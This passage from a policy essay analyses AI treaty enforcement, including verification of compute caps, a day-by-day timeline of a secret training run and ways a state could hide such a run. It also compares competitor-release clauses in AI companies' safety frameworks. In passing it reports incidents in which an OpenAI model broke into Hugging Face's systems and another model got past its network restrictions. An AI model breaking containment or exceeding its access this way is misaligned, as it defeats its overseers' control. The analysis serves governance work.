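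If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the Protective Actions discussed in the previous section. None of these responses frees the other parties from the limits on training, which is consistent with the drafters' fear of superintelligence no matter who builds it.

The Council begins with only the United States and China as members and acts only by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects and by requiring continuous monitoring of every declared data centre. But another party that suspected one of the two could not force an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of that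 treaty's council vote against it within twelve hours. That is a better rule for an AI treaty, though no member has ever requested one of these inspections, perhaps because each expects to be a target next.

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 leaves most of the judgement to national AI safety institutes. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments must make its developer pause. The proposal lists inspections, preferably by an international body, but no complaints procedure and no terms on breach or withdrawal, so the default rules would apply. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to test some aspects of a model only if it was developed in the institute's own country. B's institute could then in effect decide whether B had to impose a pause, and A could not easily allege a breach if that institute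 had approved the model.

A State using a withdrawal clause doesn't need to prove a breach, because it normally decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing State must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. They want leaving to be difficult because one departure might lead to others. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He based the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could react if an outsider started building one. Four months' notice gives A much less protection against B, which already has its data centres.

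### The secret run, day by day

The table assumes, as before, that B trains its model on about 145,000 chips for 100 days and passes the cap of 10^26 operations on day 20. If A had acted on day 15, it would have acted too early, like Hungary, because B had not yet broken clause 1. The table also assumes that A receives a credible report on day 30 and responds the same day, that A gives B a week before a full embargo, that the Council in the draft takes two days to decide, and that B objects on day 45.

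| Day | Suspending the cap (Article 65) | Chip embargo (Article 52) | Draft of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A notifies B and C | A demands compliance, gives notice and offers talks; it may hold back urgent shipments | A notifies B and the Council |
| 32 | | | B must have acknowledged the notice |
| 35 | | | B must have explained itself |
| 37 | | A stops chip sales | The Council approves an inspection, if its members agree |
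| 38 | | | B must admit inspectors |
| 100 | B's run ends | B's run ends | B's run ends, unless the inspection has stopped it |
| 120 | A could have suspended the cap if nobody had objected | | |
| About 895 | Conciliators report, if the parties use Article 66 | | |

The Convention's procedure is too slow to stop the run. Even without an objection, A could not lawfully suspend the cap until almost three weeks after B had finished, unless a tribunal accepted that the case was urgent. Arbitration under clause 6 might not be faster than conciliation, since the arbitration between Guyana and Suriname took about three and a half years. An embargo could begin in time, but B could keep using the chips it already has. Only the draft would put inspectors in the building during the run, and only if B could not veto the inspection.

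These dates depend on the speed of the chips. The draft's commentary assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, two and a half times the speed assumed here. At that rate, the same number of chips would finish in about 40 days, and the inspectors would arrive with two days left. Even at the slower speed, training would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations within the first five hours.

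### What verification could prove

A procedure that starts on day 30 is useful only if A has something to report by then. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-class chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the slower speed, B's run would take about four years on 10,000 chips, so B could not just move it to one small hidden site. It could split the run across about fifteen sites of that size, if its engineers could make them work together over long distances.

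B is more likely to use a large, well-known data centre and say it is only running existing models there. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial data as the most feasible verification method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, monitoring hardware in the chips. The first two can show where chips are and how much power they use, but clause 1 restricts what B does with the chips.

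The draft would let inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matches the operator's report. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so limiting those connections would also make training harder to hide. The drafters expect chips that can reliably monitor themselves to take another two to five years to develop. They took that estimate from a 2024 study and know of no significant progress since then.

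The draft also makes a breach easier to prove by requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. If A finds an undeclared hall with 10,000 chips in B, A does not need to know what the chips were computing to show a breach. Adding a rule like this to the example treaty would help A prove its case more than any change to Article 65.

### Acting quickly or waiting for proof

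With the earlier figures for satellites and intelligence reports, one alarm in three was correct without inspectors, and five in six were correct with them. Whether A should act at once depends on how much it would lose by waiting if B is guilty, compared with the damage it would do by acting if B is innocent. Without inspectors, acting at once is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting is more than twice the damage from acting. After an inspection, it is worthwhile if the loss is more than a fifth of the damage.

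Waiting eight days for inspectors would hardly weaken most of A's possible responses. An embargo affects B's next model more than the present run, so starting it on day 38 instead of day 30 makes little difference, provided that A holds back any large shipment in the meantime. If A wants to match B's run, the delay leaves it eight days further behind, but breaking the cap over a false alarm would do much more damage.

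Speed matters most if A can remotely stop B's chips, for instance by refusing to renew the licences described in the previous section. An eight-day delay then lets B complete 8 per cent of its run, or a fifth with the faster chips. But a mistaken short shutdown is also relatively easy to repair, because A can switch the chips back on and pay for the lost time. A treaty could therefore allow a party to stop a suspected cluster for, say, ten days on reasonable suspicion, and require an inspection and a decision before any longer shutdown. The parties would be agreeing to relax the strict rule on mistakes for this one limited measure. They should still require compensation for false alarms, or a party might use the power to slow down a rival's ordinary work.

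If B refuses to admit the inspectors, A could prove a breach of clause 2, probably a material one, without knowing anything about the run. B could answer that the building holds military secrets, which might be true. To prevent that argument, the treaty could require a party that refuses an inspection to switch off the site, while inspectors watch from outside, until the parties agree on how to look inside.

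## Release clauses in AI companies' own safety policies

A competitor of a frontier AI company may release a dangerous model without safeguards, and the largest companies have published policies that bear on what they would then do with their own models. Neither Article 60 nor the rules on countermeasures governs these policies, because both apply to States and only when an obligation has been broken. Anthropic's competitors promise it nothing in return when it publishes a safety policy, so a competitor with weak safeguards may endanger the public or break a statute, but it seldom breaches a duty to Anthropic.

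One-sided promises by States are a closer parallel to these policies. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although no State had offered anything in exchange. China continued atmospheric tests until 1980, which broke no promise to France, and France did not resume its own. In 2006 the International Law Commission concluded that a State may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. Factors in deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary include the declaration's own terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

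A careless competitor is therefore more like State D, which never signed the example treaty, than like State B. Whether its conduct releases a company depends almost entirely on the company's own policy. The two doctrines can still help to judge whether a release clause is good, because they show what governments came to require before one side could stop performing its obligations.

### What the policies allow

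OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has the most explicit release clause. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capabilities, which significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. For Critical capabilities, which create a risk with no ready precedent, it requires safeguards during development as well. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area, such as biology, if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to prove that they are.

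Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day, but a less conspicuous passage in section 4.2 may matter more. It says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's protections are sufficient. The group looks at competitors' models that have crossed the same threshold and at public evidence of their safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary review, the conditions in section 4.3 do not apply. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protections partly because of a competitor without ever announcing it.

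In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the company's 2025 announcement of the framework. That announcement had said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage and training without live internet access. But the rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 clause is the latest version that outsiders can judge.

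Anthropic once promised more. Its original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fall behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception was close to OpenAI's clause but did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the competitor.

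Version 3.0, of February 2026, reversed the arrangement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. An appendix sets out when it will hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

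- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

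Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more, but it does not necessarily promise to match a delay. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic's policies had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers had no similar ones. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitments were binding. A commenter replied that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. The commenter has the better argument, because the old footnote with this warning was an exception that Anthropic would have had to invoke, whereas the commitment to delay now begins only once Anthropic is satisfied about its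 competitors.

That difference shifts the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has four competitors, each with a 4 in 5 chance of having strong safeguards, and that it can get good evidence about any one of them half the time. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards only if it confirmed that at least one competitor lacked strong ones, which would happen about a third of the time. Under the second commitment in the appendix, Anthropic is bound only if it has good evidence that all four have strong safeguards, which would happen less than 3 per cent of the time. A lack of evidence about competitors, which kept the safeguards in place under the old policy, now leaves Anthropic free to loosen them.

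It is also hard to say whether the appendix already applies. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A doubling is also one of Anthropic's tests for a highly capable model, but that test measures overall capabilities against the company's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, and it requires the company to expect further acceleration. METR's estimate doesn't settle these points, and Anthropic decides them.

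Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate release clause. It states that some of the company's measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An earlier version added that Google's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 omits that warning from the same passage, but Google still considers competitors' conduct when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few protections, Google may treat the extra risk from releasing its own as low. It may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

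Google's rules on securing models against theft mention competitors' safeguards, but its rules on deploying models that could automate AI research don't. The distinction makes sense because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model any easier to control.

### Six questions for a release clause

The questions in the table come from the rules on material breach, proof, notice, proportionality, reversibility and the protection of people.

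| Question | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a competitor have broken a shared duty? | No, weak safeguards are enough | No, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its lead or on competitors' safety | No |
| Who verifies the competitor's conduct? | OpenAI | Anthropic, with approval by its board and a trust that helps choose the board if the comparison is decisive | Google |
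| Does the company give notice? | It must announce the change, but need not wait | It publishes risk reports; a new policy can take effect on the day of publication | Notice is not a condition for accepting a risk |
| Is the loosening proportionate? | Mostly: same capability area, safer than the competitor, no meaningful rise in risk | No fixed limit, but Anthropic must explain the comparison and the benefits | Safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, but security may merely match others' |
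| Must the company reverse it later? | No | Partly, since the duty to delay returns if its conditions do | No |
| Are protections for the public exempt? | No, although the limit on overall risk helps | Partly: it plans to keep its present protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless | No |

None of the policies requires a competitor to have breached a shared duty, and none could while competitors have no duties to one another. A company can therefore cite a competitor's weak safeguards as grounds for release even if the competitor never promised stronger ones and broke no law. The competitor then has no rule it could comply with to end the release.

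Verification is the most serious weakness. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained on 30 November that the company increasingly takes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, OpenAI can seldom "rigorously confirm" what section 4.3 requires, at least for safeguards that a competitor uses internally. It would then either almost never use the clause or accept weaker evidence than "rigorously" suggests. A State that takes countermeasures on bad evidence must at least compensate the other State, but a company that misjudges a competitor owes nothing to anyone under its own policy.

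Anthropic comes closest to an outside check. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust can also request an external review. But these bodies would judge Anthropic's reasons without giving the competitor a chance to reply. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

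OpenAI's policy limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but the requirement to stay safer than the competitor still permits a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 91 per cent and still be the safer company. If OpenAI received 10,000 such requests and the competitor 1,000, the total number that got through would rise from 200 to 1,000. The true increase would be smaller, because some of those people would have tried the competitor anyway. Almost all of the limit on loosening therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI alone decides whether an increase is "meaningful". Several companies could each find their own change too small to matter while the total danger grew considerably.

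### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 the companies came closer to exchanging promises. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed about the pace and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the wider plans for slowing down depended on the companies' cooperation and partly on regulation, and listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

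Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators unilaterally, so nothing OpenAI does can release Anthropic from it. OpenAI's pledge is harder to classify, because a promise to match Anthropic would have little content if Anthropic removed its evaluators. OpenAI would then need no doctrine of release, because its promise would be conditional by nature, like the pairs of duties to which Judge Bennouna wanted to confine the *exceptio*. Neither statement looks much like a contract, which normally needs an exchange and reasonably definite terms.

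If the companies signed a contract, a rule close to Article 60 would apply, since in American contract law one side's material breach can free the other from performing. The contract should exempt evaluators' access from that rule, for the same reason that A should not close its data centres to inspectors after B cheats. Evaluators inside each company could supply the evidence that OpenAI says it lacks and that Anthropic needs before its commitment to match competitors applies.

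On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Accord therefore creates no legal obligation that a signatory could suspend. A company that abandoned it because another had done so would need no legal justification, just as a State needs none for retorsion.

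Anthropic might still have to answer to other people. It sold shares to the public in November, and a listed company that claims to have an outside auditor after dismissing it may mislead its investors. The company could not defend itself by showing that a competitor had misled its own investors.

Anthropic's latest measures do not depend on competitors. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and will try out a rule of waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation. OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days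 in September, after one of them got past its network restrictions, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

These decisions are evidence against the view that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, but they are modest. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. It also recalls a June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which its author expected Anthropic would never have to keep. The new delay has no such condition, but it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, so its length depends on the company's judgement.

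### Why a competitor's breach is no defence under a statute

A developer owes its statutory duties to the public, so a competitor's violation does not excuse its own. European law takes a similar position, even though it rests on treaties. In 1964 Belgium and Luxembourg argued that they could ignore a ban on new import charges because the European institutions had failed to carry out their own duties. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that the founding treaty did more than create reciprocal obligations and that member states could not take the law into their own hands.

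Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. It has no exception for a developer whose competitors don't meet these requirements. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. METR (2025), which compares the code with California's law, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. Because the most careful developers set that standard, a careless one should not be able to lower it.

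California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also has no exception for reciprocal release, but a developer may be able to write one into its own safety framework. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, but leaves much of the content to them. If the framework contained a clause like OpenAI's section 4.3, a company that used the clause properly would still be complying with its framework. It would have to publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days, and could not make materially misleading statements about how it managed the risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. The European statute protects the public more firmly against reciprocal release than these two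 do, because the legislature wrote the duty.

The companies keep their legal compliance separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate document. So if OpenAI loosened its safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, its legal duties would not change.

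Liability for accidents also limits what a company can gain by pointing to its competitors. In a 1932 American case, tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The owners could argue that most tugs had no radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Competitors' conduct is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's proposals for federal law would keep this kind of liability even for companies that comply with the new rules.

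He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A statute of this kind would deal with the competitive problem better than a release clause, because it would slow all American developers equally. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure wide compliance. But foreign developers would not have to wait. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of that lead. Congress would face the same question A faces when D trains a large model. It could let a regulator shorten the wait, which is safer than letting each company decide for itself.

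### Room to compete

Anthropic makes the best argument for flexible policies. It writes that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. An unconditional promise might also be a poor guide to what a company will do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised Anthropic for largely giving up hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them silently later.

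The argument for release works well for limits on the speed of development but much less well for protections against misuse. A company that trains its next model six months late may lose its place at the frontier. A filter that blocks requests for help with nerve gas uses computing power and annoys some legitimate users, but it rarely decides which company leads. A demanding safeguard may also delay a company less than a pause would. OpenAI's new monitoring of its largest training runs needs roughly 20 per cent more computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same chips, a 100-day run would take about 20 days longer, and a company could avoid the delay by buying more chips.

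A company could therefore keep room to adjust its policy while exempting the protections that matter to outsiders from release. The test proposed earlier for treaty clauses works here too: would dropping the protection put people who took no part in the competitor's conduct in serious danger, without any further decision by the company? Under this test, a company could respond to a competitor by shortening a waiting period, dropping an ambitious research goal or releasing a harmless product early. But it should not remove filters against weapons, weaken the security of its model weights or train a model without proper containment. It should also keep its evaluators, since they help to show whether the other protections are still working.

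Shortening a waiting period can be harmful, because researchers may have no other time to discover that a new model is dangerous. If a company is unsure whether it can control the model, the wait protects outsiders and should stay. A filter against misuse, however, may be pointless once a competitor has published the weights of an equally capable model, as in the example of clause 4. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk already covers that case, provided that the company must show that the two models are equally useful for making weapons.

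While OpenAI is rewriting its framework, it could add a clause that requires an outside evaluator to confirm what the competitor has done. The clause could also require 30 days' public notice with reasons, unless the notice itself would help attackers. Each adjustment could expire after six months unless the evaluator confirmed that the competitor was still careless. The same limits should apply when the Safety Advisory Group considers competitors' models in an ordinary review, since OpenAI could otherwise avoid section 4.3 altogether. The 30-day and six-month periods are only suggestions. A company that feared losing its lead would want shorter periods for decisions about speed, but it has much less reason to object to them for safeguards, where a month's delay gives a competitor little advantage.
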